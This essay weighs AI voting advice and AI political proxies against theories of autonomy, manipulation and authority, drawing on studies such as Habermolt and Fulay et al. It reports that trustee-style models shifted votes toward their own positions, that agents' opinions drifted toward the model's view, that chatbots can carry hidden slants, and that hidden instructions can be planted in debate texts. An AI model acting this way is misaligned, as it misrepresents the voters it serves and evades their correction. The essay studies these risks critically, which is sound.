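Suppose a committee member first thinks the county should borrow 20 million dollars. The adviser suggests 40 million, and she settles on 30 million. Her weight of advice is (30 − 20)/(40 − 20) = 0.5, meaning she moved halfway to the adviser's figure. A weight of 0 would mean she didn't move, and a weight of 1 would mean she adopted the adviser's figure. If she had started at 40 million, the formula would divide by zero, because someone who already agrees with the adviser can't show how much the advice moved her.

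The formula measures only movement, so a member who found the argument for 40 million convincing and one who didn't read it can both have a weight of 1. An average can also mislead, since it is 0.5 both when every member moves halfway toward the advice and when half ignore it and half adopt it completely.

For yes-or-no questions, we can similarly compare how often votes match the advice before and after members see it. Suppose two committees, in North County and South County, each vote on 100 proposals and agree with their adviser 95 times. Before seeing the advice, the members write down how they would vote. These first votes would have matched the advice 93 times in North County and 60 times in South County.

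North County started with 7 disagreements, so the adviser changed the committee's mind on at most 7 proposals, and perhaps on only 2. South County started with 40 disagreements and ended with 5, so at least 35 of its decisions changed to match the advice. Both committees ended up agreeing with the adviser equally often, but the adviser may have determined about a third of South County's decisions and almost none of North County's.

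South County may still be the better governed of the two if its adviser was usually right. Some of the 35 decisions might also have changed without AI, because committee members persuade each other. Checking this would require a comparable committee that debates the same proposals without AI. North County's result doesn't completely rule out influence from its adviser either. If the members had spent years asking the same chatbot about transport, it could have shaped the views they wrote down "beforehand". Lukes's worry applies here, and the test only works if members formed their first views before the chatbot influenced them.

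### Newspapers and friends do the same

One objection is that this kind of influence isn't new. Newspapers choose which issues to cover, put them in order and write the headlines. Friends tell each other what an election is really about. Dahl, quoted by Lukes, wrote that political leaders "also shape preferences". If a county governed itself when its voters got their views from the local paper, it presumably still does when some of them get theirs from Claude.

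Critics answer that AI advice differs in scale, apparent neutrality, personal tailoring and opacity. On scale, Yeung notes that a speed hump affects one or two vehicles at a time, while a single change to Facebook's algorithm can affect millions of users at once. But national television also reached millions at once, so the difference in scale is one of degree. For now, older media reach more voters, since few people ask AI for help with a vote.

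Apparent neutrality is also a matter of degree. Many readers know which way their newspaper leans, and an editorial that endorses a candidate is plainly an opinion, while a chatbot's answer carries no such signal. But encyclopedias and public broadcasters have long presented themselves as neutral too, and some people distrust them anyway.

Personal tailoring comes closest to making AI advice different in kind from other influences. A newspaper gives everyone the same front page, so opponents of the bus loan can read a slanted article and reply to it. A friend can fit an argument to one listener, but can do this for only a few people. A chatbot can give millions of people answers fitted to each of them, which nobody else sees. Targeted campaign advertisements already do some of this, though they can't answer questions. The tailoring measured so far is small. In the Princeton study, ChatGPT's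 memory of its users barely changed its answers.

Opacity is harder to judge. Danaher notes that even programmers often can't say exactly why a machine-learning system produced a particular result, whereas a reader can at least ask an editor to explain a headline. But editors don't fully know their own reasons either. Schneier and Sanders argue that AI systems are easier to study than people. Researchers can ask a chatbot the same question a thousand times, changing one word each time, which wouldn't be practical with an editor. This helps researchers more than it helps a voter who has only one answer.

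Companies could tell users how their systems influence them, but Yeung doubts that this would solve the problem. She cites an estimate that reading every online privacy policy one accepts would take 244 hours a year. Users who read a general notice that an algorithm serves the company's commercial success still wouldn't know if the algorithm also favoured certain candidates. Newspaper readers can protect themselves more simply by buying a second paper. Chatbot users can ask a second chatbot, but this helps only if it doesn't share the first one's slant.

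## The case that asking for advice is an exercise of autonomy

People who defend asking for advice agree with the critics that newspapers, friends and chatbots shape what voters want, but parents, teachers and workmates do too. If influence alone meant that a vote wasn't the voter's own, nobody would ever have cast her own vote. The defenders conclude that autonomy can't mean freedom from influence, and that anyone who objects to AI advice has to say what is wrong with AI's influence in particular.

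They also point out that people choose whom to ask. A voter who is unsure about the bus loan might call a cousin who drives a bus and avoid her brother-in-law, who opposes all taxes. She has reasons for both decisions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002), even someone who does exactly what her adviser recommends has first judged that she should. On this view, influence is objectionable only when it bypasses a person's reasoning or exploits its weaknesses, and ordinary advice does neither.

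According to the same entry, having authority over one's actions doesn't guarantee having power over them. A president may sign every law without deciding anything, and a person may likewise approve of motives she doesn't control. There is also a limit to what choosing an adviser can justify. The voter can allow for her cousin's bias because she knows he drives a bus, but if she asks a chatbot because she wrongly believes it has no stake in the loan, she can't allow for that stake.

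So the defenders need to explain which influences leave people in control of themselves. Philosophers have offered several explanations, which lead to different conclusions about AI advisers.

### Standing behind one's own wishes

In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that people have desires about their own desires. An unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants not to act on that desire. If he takes the drug anyway, then for Frankfurt his will isn't free. Frankfurt was writing about free will, but philosophers of autonomy adopted the idea, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* explain.

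Suppose a voter wants to reject the bus loan because taxes annoy her, but she would rather be someone who votes with her carless neighbours in mind. If she votes out of annoyance, the vote isn't fully hers. If she instead endorses her dislike of taxes, the vote is hers, whether she got that dislike from her father or from ChatGPT.

Gerald Dworkin thought the source did matter. Vice's *Personal Autonomy* (1999) sets out his two conditions for autonomy. The first, *authenticity*, requires a person to identify with her beliefs, desires and values after critical reflection. The second, *procedural independence*, requires that nothing has influenced this identification in a way that makes it alien to her. Vice argues that someone can meet both conditions and still lack autonomy.

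"Identify" is also ambiguous. If it only means admitting that a desire is one's own, even the unwilling addict meets the condition. If it means approving of the desire, the condition is too strict, because a voter who opposes the loan to spite the mayor may be ashamed of her spite and still be fully responsible for her vote. Partly because of such objections, Dworkin dropped the requirement and instead required the capacity to ask whether one identifies with a desire.

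Neither philosopher restricts what the desire can be for, so a voter who has thought about it and wants to follow her union on every ballot measure can be autonomous while deferring. This helps the defenders' case considerably.

### Manipulation as hidden influence

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) focuses on the influence rather than the desire it produces, and defines manipulation as hidden influence on another person's decision-making. Persuasion is open, since it offers reasons or incentives that people can take or leave. Coercion is also open. A robber leaves his victim only one acceptable option, but the victim knows what is happening and makes the decision himself. A manipulator interferes with how the person makes the decision.

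Their example is a man who loves martinis but shouldn't drink. If his friends parade martinis in front of him and he gives in, they have tempted him, but the choice was his. Suppose other friends secretly agree to keep him sober and post articles about alcohol and weight gain where he is bound to see them. He reads the articles and decides not to drink. These friends have manipulated him, even though he agrees that he shouldn't drink and has reasoned well.

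Susser and colleagues therefore identify manipulation by whether people are aware of the influence, rather than by whether it appeals to their reason. This corrects the defenders' claim that bad influence has to bypass or exploit reasoning, because a chatbot could give a voter sound arguments and still manipulate her by hiding its goal.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected that hiddenness is hard to define, since nobody knows everything that affects their choices. Must a government that puts graphic warnings on cigarette packs also explain the psychology behind them? Susser and colleagues answer that people only need to be able to rely on their ordinary assumptions. Smokers can guess why the warnings are there and roughly how they work. But if the alcohol lobby had bribed officials to introduce the warnings so that smokers would take up drinking instead, the influence would have been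 hidden.

On their account, a chatbot can manipulate a voter without changing her decision. If it covertly pushes her to vote against the loan when she would have rejected it anyway, it has still manipulated her, although it hasn't steered the result. Their account also requires the hiding to be intentional, so a chatbot that favours no because of an accident in its training may steer the whole county without manipulating anyone.

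Some philosophers think manipulation can also be done openly. *Self++* (Piumsomboon, 2026), a design proposal for AI assistants in virtual and augmented reality, lists three accounts of manipulation: bypassing someone's reasoning, tricking them, and putting them under pressure that is hard to resist. A chatbot that asks "Are you sure?" each time a voter leans toward yes hides nothing, but it might count as manipulative under the third account.

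### Good company

*Relational* accounts of autonomy start from the fact that people learn to think for themselves from other people. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a broad effort among philosophers to show that social ties need not conflict with deciding for oneself. On some of these accounts, a person needs enough self-respect and trust in her own judgment to form her own point of view, and others can keep her from developing that self-respect and trust. For example, a husband who laughs whenever his wife talks politics may harm her autonomy more than a partisan newspaper does.

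An adviser should be judged mainly by how it affects the voter's trust in her own judgment over time. A chatbot that patiently explains a bond measure to someone who has always felt too stupid to vote is helping her, but not if it leaves her convinced that she can't fill in a ballot without it, even if each answer is excellent. Self-trust can't be the only test, though, because flattery also raises it.

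### Four advisers on the bus loan

Suppose a voter gets advice from one of four sources. The transport workers' union urges her in a leaflet to vote yes because the new line will create jobs. A voting advice application finds that her views are closer to the yes campaign's. One chatbot explains the loan and links each claim to a source. Another has an undisclosed slant toward no, either put there by its maker or accidental. In each case, she thinks over the advice and stands behind her vote. The table shows whether the vote is her own in each case.

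| Adviser | Frankfurt | Dworkin | Hidden influence | Relational views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Union leaflet | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless workmates punish dissent |
| Voting advice application | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chatbot with sources | Yes | Probably | Yes | Depends on whether she keeps using her own judgment |
| Chatbot slanted on purpose | Yes | Not if the slant affected her reflection | No | Probably not |
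| Chatbot slanted by accident | Yes | Not if the slant affected her reflection | Yes | Depends on whether she keeps using her own judgment |

The leaflet is the most one-sided of the four, but it is acceptable on every account. It would fail the hidden-influence test if a bus manufacturer had secretly paid for it. The application would also fail if its editors had picked the statements to favour one campaign, because users assume they didn't.

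The accounts differ most on the slanted chatbot. Under Frankfurt's account, using it is compatible with autonomy even when the slant is deliberate, which seems a good reason not to rely on his account alone. Dworkin's account treats both deliberate and unintended slants as threats to autonomy, as long as "alien" covers a bias nobody intended. The hidden-influence account treats two identical answers differently depending on what the maker intended, which outsiders can rarely find out. For instance, IBTimes UK's report on Convovo's test shows that two models emphasised different issues, but not whether anyone wanted them to.

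It also gives makers a reason not to look for slants, because a company that never checks can't intend to hide a slant. But this excuse no longer works once someone shows the company its chatbot's slant, because keeping quiet after that is intentional hiding.

The third and fourth advisers can also be the same chatbot. Links show where each claim came from, but not why the chatbot's answer covered debt rather than jobs.

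### Refusing an adult who asks

If asking for advice is an exercise of autonomy, refusing to give it needs a justification. The defenders call such a refusal *paternalism*, which means interfering with people for their own good as if they couldn't judge it themselves. An adult who asks which candidate fits her views and gets a lecture on making up her own mind may reasonably feel treated like a child.

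The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) distinguishes basic autonomy from ideal autonomy. Basic autonomy is the minimal status of being responsible and able to speak for oneself. Most adults have it, and it is what protects them from paternalism. Ideal autonomy is a goal that perhaps nobody reaches. A voter who copies a list of names from Claude falls well short of the ideal, but that doesn't give anyone the right to manage her choices.

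This is a strong argument against withholding advice in order to improve the voter's character. It is weaker against withholding advice to protect other people, because protecting the county from a crooked sheriff isn't paternalism. Respect for autonomy can also support either side. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative dimensions of autonomy* derives duties from it not to manipulate people or interfere paternalistically, as well as positive duties to support their autonomy. A regulator could appeal to the duty not to manipulate, and a voter who wants help could appeal to the duty to support autonomy.

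How much advice is withheld also matters. Adam Johnson lost very little when ChatGPT offered him a comparison instead of a recommendation. He could also have asked another chatbot for a recommendation, but a law binding all chatbots would have removed that option.

Erikson also argues that people who know little about politics lose most when chatbots refuse to give voting advice. Detailed party platforms are hard to use without some prior knowledge of politics. Even voting advice applications such as Vote Compass and EU&I mostly attract educated, politically interested people who are often well-informed already. Chatbots are already widely used, and they answer almost any question at any hour, at the user's level and without judging her. Erikson criticises Brazil's ban on chatbot voting advice partly because it gives up these benefits.

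Erikson's point about the older tools seems right, but it doesn't follow that chatbots reach the people those tools miss. She gives no figures on the education or political interest of people who ask chatbots how to vote. Someone who uses ChatGPT for recipes may never think to ask it about the county commission. The voters in the press reports weren't obviously disengaged, since Rikki Powers and Jeremiah Hain had both done their own research for earlier ballots. Age is the best evidence for her argument, because young people were more willing to ask in most of the surveys.

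Newcomers to politics are also the least able to notice bad advice. Erikson herself reports that in the Dutch data protection authority's test, popular chatbots recommended two of 15 parties far too often. A first-time voter probably wouldn't wonder why the same two parties kept coming up, as a political science student might.

### When the advice shaped the judge

The defenders say that a preference is the voter's own if she endorses it after thinking it over. The main objection is that the advice that shaped her preference may also have produced her endorsement of it. If a chatbot persuaded her that public debt matters most, she will use that belief when she thinks her preference over.

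The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* describes a woman raised to believe that women should be subordinate to men. On reflection, she judges her life good and approves of her own submissiveness. It is hard to say what is missing on Frankfurt's account. Requiring her to endorse the values behind her approval only moves the problem up a level, because that endorsement would need checking too.

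Jon Elster described one way this happens without a teacher. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), he used the fable of the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. He called the result an *adaptive preference*, one that people unknowingly adjust to what they think they can get, because wanting the impossible is unpleasant. He contrasted this with training oneself to want less, which a person does knowingly and for reasons. Lukes's residents, who have come to see bad buses as a fact of life, may have adapted this way.

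An adviser can set off the same process by misdescribing the options. Suppose a chatbot doesn't mention that parking fees could pay for the buses. A voter who can't afford higher taxes might talk herself into liking her drive to work. Elster's work suggests testing this preference by restoring the missing option. If she hears about the parking fees and wants the buses again, her preference for driving was sour grapes. But if she still prefers to drive after a year of taking the bus, she has probably learned that preference from experience.

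This test helps only with preferences that depend on the options, not with a new priority such as avoiding debt. In 1991 John Christman proposed a more general test, based on a desire's history. A person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she meets three conditions, which Mele quotes in *History and Personal Autonomy* (1993). She didn't resist the desire's development while paying attention to it, or wouldn't have resisted if she had paid attention. Her lack of resistance didn't come from anything that inhibits self-reflection. And her reflection is at least minimally rational and free of self-deception. In later work Christman asked whether she would feel alienated from the desire after reflecting on how she came to have it.

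If the voter learns that the chatbot brought up debt because its maker had a deal with a toll-road company, she will probably want to reconsider. If she learns that it did so because she had mentioned her mortgage, she may not mind. The test doesn't depend on intentions, so it can also detect an accidental slant, which the hidden-influence account doesn't cover.

For Christman, this matters in politics as well as in private life. He writes in *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy* that the liberal view of legitimate government assumes citizens can critically appraise their own political convictions. Citizens who couldn't do that might support a government without making it legitimate in the liberal sense.

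### Influence that survives disclosure

Defenders of asking for advice can accept Christman's test. They reply that it rules out only influence people would reject if they knew about it, and that most advice isn't like that. The union leaflet has its author's name at the bottom. A voter who learns that her concern for carless neighbours came from a long talk with Claude may be glad she had the talk.

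This is a good reply, but disclosure can give the wrong result in both directions. A voter might drop a sensible worry about lead pipes when she learns that a plumbing company's chatbot raised it, even though the pipes still contain lead. Or the advice might be so effective that she keeps the preference it gave her. If she now thinks debt matters more than anything, she may be grateful to whoever alerted her to it, whatever their motives. Christman's second condition is meant to exclude these cases, but it is hard to say what "inhibits self-reflection" without already knowing which reflection is autonomous.

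One partial remedy is to ask the voter, before the conversation, what would count as a fair way of changing her mind (new facts, say, or an argument she hadn't considered) and what wouldn't (influence from a sponsor she didn't know about). The chatbot can't have shaped those standards unless she has already been using it for years.

Knowing about an influence may also not be enough to escape it. In *Knowledge Isn't Power*, Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025) argue that people who understand what a social robot is may still be unable to resist bonding with it, just as filmgoers care about characters they know are invented. Their argument applies only partly to chatbots, because it concerns physical robots, which they say provoke stronger reactions than characters on a screen. Experiments are needed to show whether disclosure works in practice.

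A chatbot poses a further problem, because its own makers can't fully explain its answers. If nobody knows why it brought up debt, the voter can't learn how her preference was formed, or find out whether she would reject it if she did. She therefore can't apply Christman's test, though the advice may still pass it.

But the cigarette warnings suggest that she can do without a complete explanation if she knows whether her ordinary assumptions about the chatbot are true, such as that nobody paid for its answer and that it would treat a yes voter the same way. Its maker can tell her a lot about this without understanding every step inside the model. It can publish the instructions it gives the chatbot on political questions and say who pays for the chatbot. It can also test many versions of a question about the bus loan and report how often the answers mention debt, jobs and rents. If debt came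 up in 90% of the answers and jobs in 10%, a voter could correct for that, even if nobody knew the cause.

A voter can't learn from averages what happened in her own conversation, where the chatbot's answers depended on what she had said about herself. Piumsomboon proposes that AI assistants show their intent, reasoning and uncertainty, and let users contest or override them. A chatbot can easily let a voter contest its advice, but showing her its reasoning is harder. If she asks why it brought up debt, it will give her a fluent answer, but she can't check whether that answer describes what actually happened, and the chatbot may be unable to identify the reason. She can still check its facts against the sources, but she has good reason to be slower to adopt its view of what matters most.

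## The case for delegating openly, and the case against

Democracies already let people hand over much more power than a chatbot user does. Representatives pass most laws. In elections with closed party lists, voters choose a party that has already ranked its candidates. A British voter who can't get to the polls can appoint a proxy to vote for her. Supporters of AI advice argue that if all this is legitimate, AI advice must be too, since an adviser receives less power than a representative, a party or a proxy.

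The argument assumes that if people may transfer a lot of power, they may also transfer a little, which isn't true in general. A man may give his sister his car because he agrees to the gift. It doesn't follow that she may borrow it without telling him, even though borrowing takes less from him.

Delegation depends on similar conditions. The British voter names her proxy on a form, limits the arrangement to certain elections or a certain period, and can cancel it. Representatives vote in public and serve limited terms. A voter who copies a chatbot's list of names has declared nothing and set no limits, and she can't take back power she doesn't realise she gave away. She may also have given away at least as much power, because a list copied down a long ballot can determine thirty of her votes, while a proxy for the bus loan casts only one.

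Defenders of AI advice can answer that a voter has no need to cancel it, because she is free to ignore the next answer. They can add that people have always followed the advice of well-read relatives without any formal delegation. This argument holds for a voter who knows how heavily she relies on the adviser. So the comparison with delegation supports advice that people knowingly ask for and weigh, but not silent deference, which Sorota considers an old habit of democracies.

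*The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026) compares reliance on people with reliance on AI. It uses "AI delegation" to mean adopting an AI's answer with little checking, which is closer to deference. When people delegate to a doctor or a lawyer, they hand over part of a decision, can contest the result, and can hold the professional to account. With a language model, they may hand over the whole decision to a system whose reasoning they can't inspect and against which they have no recourse. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno acknowledge that nobody yet knows how common this is.

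### When following is better than deciding

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz explained when a person should follow someone else's decision instead of her own judgment. He called his theory the *service conception* of authority because it holds that an authority is there to serve the people under it. On this view, an authority is justified if following it helps a person act better on reasons that already apply to her. For example, a patient has good reason to avoid a dangerous mix of drugs, and she will avoid it more reliably by obeying her pharmacist than by studying chemistry. The pharmacist therefore has authority over which drugs she combines, but not over unrelated decisions such as whom she marries.

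For Raz, following an authority means letting its instruction replace one's own weighing of the reasons, not just giving its view extra weight. A patient who adjusts the dose her pharmacist set to suit her hunches would bring back the mistakes she went to the pharmacist to avoid. Deference can therefore be respectable, and not just lazy, when a voter's proxy serves her reasons better than she could.

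Raz added a second condition, that getting the matter right must be more important than deciding it for oneself. A matchmaker might pick better husbands than women pick for themselves, but most women would still want to choose.

The comparison between voting and choosing a husband is debatable. A bad marriage mostly hurts the couple, but a bad vote can harm the whole county, which is a reason to put getting the right answer first. But elections are also meant to show what citizens themselves think, and a vote that only repeats a proxy's judgment doesn't show that. Which matters more probably depends on the ballot item. Few people would mind letting a competent proxy choose the county coroner, but many would mind letting one decide their vote on abortion. The bus loan involves both kinds of question, because forecasting passenger numbers is a job for experts but deciding how much to pay for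 neighbours without cars is not.

Raz also thought that an authority can help people only if they can reliably tell that it has authority. Patients can judge a pharmacist by their licence and by whether the pills make them ill. But there is no list of correct votes on moral questions, so a voter can't check whether a proxy meets Raz's first condition where values are at stake.

### How an AI proxy would work

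*AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (AI Frontiers, 2025), taken from Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders's book *Rewiring Democracy*, describes an AI proxy that learns a citizen's views from her voting history and her conversations with it. When a new measure comes up, the proxy predicts her position. It doesn't need to consult her if her record makes the answer clear; otherwise, it asks clarifying questions. She can also have it guess her answers to real or invented questions and correct the wrong ones, which improves the model and shows her how far to trust it. She decides how often it checks with her.

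The proxy's powers could grow in stages. At first it would only suggest how to vote, which might help people cope with ballots with hundreds of items. Later it could vote on its owner's behalf, though Schneier and Sanders call this far more speculative. In the most radical version, millions of proxies would debate and vote on laws together, and each would ask its owner to vote in person on the issues the owner cares about most.

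César Hidalgo, who directs the Center for Collective Learning, proposed something similar in a 2018 TED talk and called it *augmented democracy*. His starting point was low turnout. He writes in *Augmented Democracy* that Madrid lets residents decide how to invest tens of millions of euros, yet only a few proposals get more than a few dozen votes. He concludes that people lack time and attention, not ways to communicate.

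Hidalgo's solution is a *digital twin*, a software model of a citizen that predicts how she would vote on each bill before parliament. It learns from surveys, her corrections and, if she agrees, what she reads and buys. She can withdraw her data at any time. She picks the prediction algorithm from an open market and can switch to another. The votes would have no legal force, because he wanted unofficial trials that show how much support a bill would have had among the users. He thought the software of the time was far from good enough, but language models have since made such a twin much easier to build.

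In *Habermolt*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) put a related system online. An agent interviews each user and saves her views as text. It checks the open debates at intervals the user chooses and joins those on which it has enough material. It writes an opinion in her name, may propose a joint statement, and ranks everyone's proposals. A voting rule then picks the winning statement. The user may not know about a debate the agent has joined, but she can edit everything it has written for her. A weekly email points her to one of the agent's actions that may have misrepresented her.

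### How well models predict a person's choices

The usual accuracy figure for such systems comes from *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo, 2024), reprinted in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026). During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, 267 volunteers made 8,719 choices between pairs of proposals from the programmes of Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro. The researchers trained six language models on data from half of the volunteers, then used them to predict the other half's choices from traits such as age, sex, education and political orientation.

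The best model was right 76.68% of the time and three others were right about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. In 21 of 24 comparisons, the models also beat the simple rule that left-wing voters always prefer Lula's proposals and conservatives always prefer Bolsonaro's, so they had picked up differences within each camp. But all six models were more accurate for liberals than for conservatives, and for people with a college education than for people without one.

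The models were more useful for estimating the group's overall preferences than for predicting individual choices. The choices of a random 5% of the volunteers, about 13 people, explained only around 30% of the variation in how popular the proposals were across the whole group. Adding predicted choices for some of the other volunteers raised this to about 75%. A system that gets nearly a quarter of its individual predictions wrong can therefore still be useful as an opinion poll, but that error rate would be hard to accept in a proxy.

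These figures are now mostly of historical interest, because the models are several generations old and had to predict strangers' choices without seeing any earlier ones. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025) cites a 2023 experiment in which models given people's past votes accurately predicted their votes on new statements. Those models were also well calibrated, meaning that predictions made with 80% confidence were right about 80% of the time. A proxy needs good calibration to ask its owner only about the doubtful cases.

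Habermolt gives some reason for caution. When agents wrote opinions from memory alone, the opinions in a debate were more alike (average similarity 0.745, where 1 means identical) than opinions that followed an interview on the topic (0.649). In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions opened with the same phrase. Longer user profiles didn't make the opinions more distinctive. Low and colleagues suspect that the model's own view of a topic was replacing the user's. But they had only 33 interview-based opinions, and similarity is an indirect sign of error, because some users may really agree.

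### Small errors that lean one way

Suppose 100,000 people vote on the bus loan through AI proxies, and 52,000 of them want it. If a share $y$ of voters want yes, and the proxies misread a share $a$ of the yes voters and a share $b$ of the no voters, the share of yes votes is

$$y(1-a) + (1-y)b$$

The table compares two systems. One misreads both sides equally often, and the other misreads yes voters more often.

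| | Even errors | Leaning errors |
|---|---|---|
| Yes voters misread | 5% | 7% |
| No voters misread | 5% | 2% |
| Yes votes lost | 2,600 | 3,640 |
| Yes votes gained | 2,400 | 960 |
| Total mistakes | 5,000 | 4,600 |
| Final yes votes | 51,800 | 49,320 |
| Result | Loan passes | Loan fails |

The leaning system reverses the result even though it makes fewer mistakes and each voter's proxy has, on average, a better than 95% chance of voting as she wants. Errors that affect both sides equally shrink the majority but rarely overturn it. If the proxies were as inaccurate as the best Brazilian model and misread both sides equally, "yes" would still win with about 51.1%. An accuracy figure is therefore little help in judging whether proxies steer an electorate unless we also know the direction of the errors.

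A proxy's errors can favor one side even if nobody intends it. If a model predicts conservatives less well and most conservatives oppose the loan, it will turn more no votes into yes votes than yes votes into no votes. A proxy may also favor one side because its designers want it to do more than copy its owner. A perfect copy saves her time but repeats her mistakes, so it doesn't meet the requirement in Raz's theory that it help her act better on her reasons. Political theorists call a representative who follows voters' wishes a *delegate*, and one who uses his own judgment about their interests a *trustee*.

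In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested both roles on invented American voters. As a delegate, a model predicted how each voter would vote. As a trustee, in one version of the test, it scored from 0 to 100 how a yes vote and a no vote would each affect the voter's welfare in each of six five-year periods. The researchers then added up the scores, giving later periods more or less weight.

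The weight given to each period can change the vote. Suppose a trustee gives the bus loan 40 points for the first five years, when taxes rise, and 70 for each of the five later periods. Rejecting the loan gets 60 points for the first five years and 50 for each later period. If all periods count equally, yes wins by 390 to 310. If each period counts a fifth as much as the one before, no wins by about 72 to 57.

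Trustees that favoured the long term generally moved closer to expert consensus on topics such as vaccines and carbon emissions, but on disputed topics they moved closer to the model's own position, meaning its answer when no voter was specified. Average support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%. Votes cast on behalf of Republican profiles matched the model's position 19% of the time with a delegate and nearly 62% with a trustee. For Democrats, the figure fell from 92% to 86%. Profiles with incomes under $50,000 shifted much more than those with incomes over $100,000.

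The drift wasn't universal. One of the four models, for instance, moved away from its own position on the minimum wage. A language model wrote the voters' biographies, so Fulay and colleagues can't say what real Republicans would want or whether the trustee served them well. Still, their results suggest that a proxy with more freedom to judge is more likely to vote according to its own leanings.

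### Nobody to vote out

Critics object that an AI can't lose an election or answer for what it did. In *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (2026), the political scientist David Altman raises a similar worry about campaigns, asking whom citizens should hold accountable when a critical argument comes from an AI.

A supporter of proxies can reply that an owner can dismiss her proxy at any time, while a voter may have to wait six years to remove a US senator. Human proxies aren't very accountable either. Because the ballot is secret, a British voter who appoints a friend as her proxy can't check whether the friend followed her instructions.

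But the prospect of dismissal also makes a senator careful, because he has a career to lose. An AI proxy loses nothing when its owner replaces it, so the company behind it has to be accountable instead, through lost customers or legal liability. The threat of losing customers works only if people notice bad votes, and in a large election one wrong vote has no visible effect on anybody.

Altman is also concerned about speed. He studies referendums that citizens start themselves, and he thinks they can relieve political pressure if people have time to debate them. He fears that AI will make them so cheap and frequent that politics becomes a "permanent plebiscite", in which the public decides one issue after another based on its immediate mood. He blames AI campaigning for this, not proxies, but proxies that let officials poll the public continuously would remove another source of delay. Altman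 proposes a compulsory pause for debate before each vote. Proxies could observe such a pause too, though it would help little if their owners didn't use it to think.

### What citizens learn by taking part

John Stuart Mill would have objected even to a flawless proxy. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), he imagined a wise and kind despot who manages everything well, and expected the people under him to become passive. Mill thought that taking part in public business educates people, because a juror or a parish officer has to "weigh interests not his own". Someone whose proxy votes on the bus loan, even correctly, does not have to think about neighbours without cars.

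Mill's argument is a weaker objection to delegated voting than it first appears. He wrote elsewhere that a political act done once every few years leaves a person's mind much as it was, and he thought people learned mainly from regular duties and political discussion. A voter who lets a proxy choose the coroner and spends the evening debating bus service may learn more than one who votes alone in thirty races. Hidalgo similarly hopes that the predicted votes of digital twins would start debates, and says he never meant to hand democracy over to "a senate of digital twins".

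The objection is stronger when proxies also do the discussing, as they do on Habermolt. Low and colleagues point out that deliberation is supposed to change people through an exchange of reasons, but users of their platform are absent for most of it. A user may change her mind when she reads the winning statement, but the platform provides no way to tell whether the statement was the cause. *Democracy on Mars 3*, an essay about how settlers on Mars might govern themselves with AI, is hopeful about personal AI representatives but concedes that treating people separately and totaling their views misses something, because democracy should also bring communities together. Schneier and Sanders accept much of this criticism. They warn that, apart from losing skills through disuse, people could lose their own convictions if they start to believe the AI's version of their preferences.

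However, Mill's defenders have to compare proxies with what people do now. Most residents of Madrid weren't debating the city's investments before anyone offered them a twin. Someone who takes no part in a decision loses no education by using a proxy, though they may lose a reason to start taking part.

### Yesterday's preferences

A proxy learns from what its owner has said and done, so it may keep voting according to her old views. If she opposed every new tax for ten years and then had a child who needs the bus, her proxy might still vote against a tax to fund buses. Proxies would also preserve adaptive preferences, such as the low expectations of residents who have got used to bad buses.

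Hidalgo raises the possibility of giving stated preferences an expiry date, after which the twin would have to ask the person again. This would limit how long an old view can count, but people would lose some of the time that proxies are supposed to save them. A sensible rule might have the twin ask about parking every few years and about war before each vote.

Corrections can also fix mistakes, provided that people make them. Of the 91 Habermolt users who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted on the site, only 8 had ever revised one. The platform was built around correction, and Low and colleagues read the figure as a sign that the safeguard barely works. The other 83 users may have been satisfied, though, or had little at stake on an experimental website. Correcting an agent improves only its future contributions. The user has to find and fix the old ones herself, which takes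 longer the more active the agent has been. The platform also can't distinguish a corrected mistake from a change of mind.

### The company in between

AI proxies might free voters from parties and politicians but make them dependent on an AI company that nobody elected. British law lets one person vote on behalf of no more than four others in a parliamentary election, whereas a popular AI proxy might vote for millions. Its maker could change all those votes by updating the model, and so could an outsider who broke into the system.

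Hidalgo wants to prevent this by making augmented democracy work like email, which no single company runs, instead of like Facebook. Users could keep their data with a provider of their choice, or at home, and let competing algorithms process it. He admits that such decentralised systems are harder to update and improve.

Competition protects voters from a company that abuses its position, but may not protect them from a leaning that most models share. On Habermolt, users could bring agents from outside, which may have run on other models. The outside agents' opinions were about as similar to one another as those of the site's own agents (a similarity of 0.747, compared with 0.745). A voter who changes providers may therefore get a proxy with much the same opinions.

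Gudiño-Rosero also studies attacks in which someone hides instructions to the AI in an ordinary-looking contribution to a debate, to make it emphasize some opinions or suppress others. A market of providers doesn't remove this danger, because every proxy in a debate has to read what the other side wrote.

### A mandate and a log

Some conclude that open delegation would protect people better than informal advice does. A proxy can have a written mandate, such as "Vote for better public transport unless it costs my household more than 50 dollars a year, and ask me about anything to do with schools." It can log each vote and the part of the mandate behind it. Under a proposal in Geneva's online consultation *What role should artificial intelligence play in democratic processes?*, a citizen's digital twin would also tell her in advance how it will vote and why. She could correct the decision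 and later verify the vote.

A mandate makes it possible to test whether a proxy leans toward one side. A chatbot conversation leaves a transcript but no mandate, so there is nothing to compare the advice with. In the bus loan example, auditors could privately ask 1,000 users how they want to vote and compare the answers with the proxies' choices. The even system would change about 26 yes votes to no and 24 no votes to yes. The leaning system would change about 36 yes votes to no and 10 no votes to yes, a gap that would rarely occur by chance.

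This is a good argument for mandates and audits, but a weaker one for handing over the vote. Habermolt suggests that few users would read their logs, so auditors would have to provide most of the protection. In public elections, a log is also dangerous. The secret ballot makes it hard to buy votes or punish voters because people can't prove how they voted. If a citizen can verify her proxy's vote, a vote buyer or employer can demand the proof.

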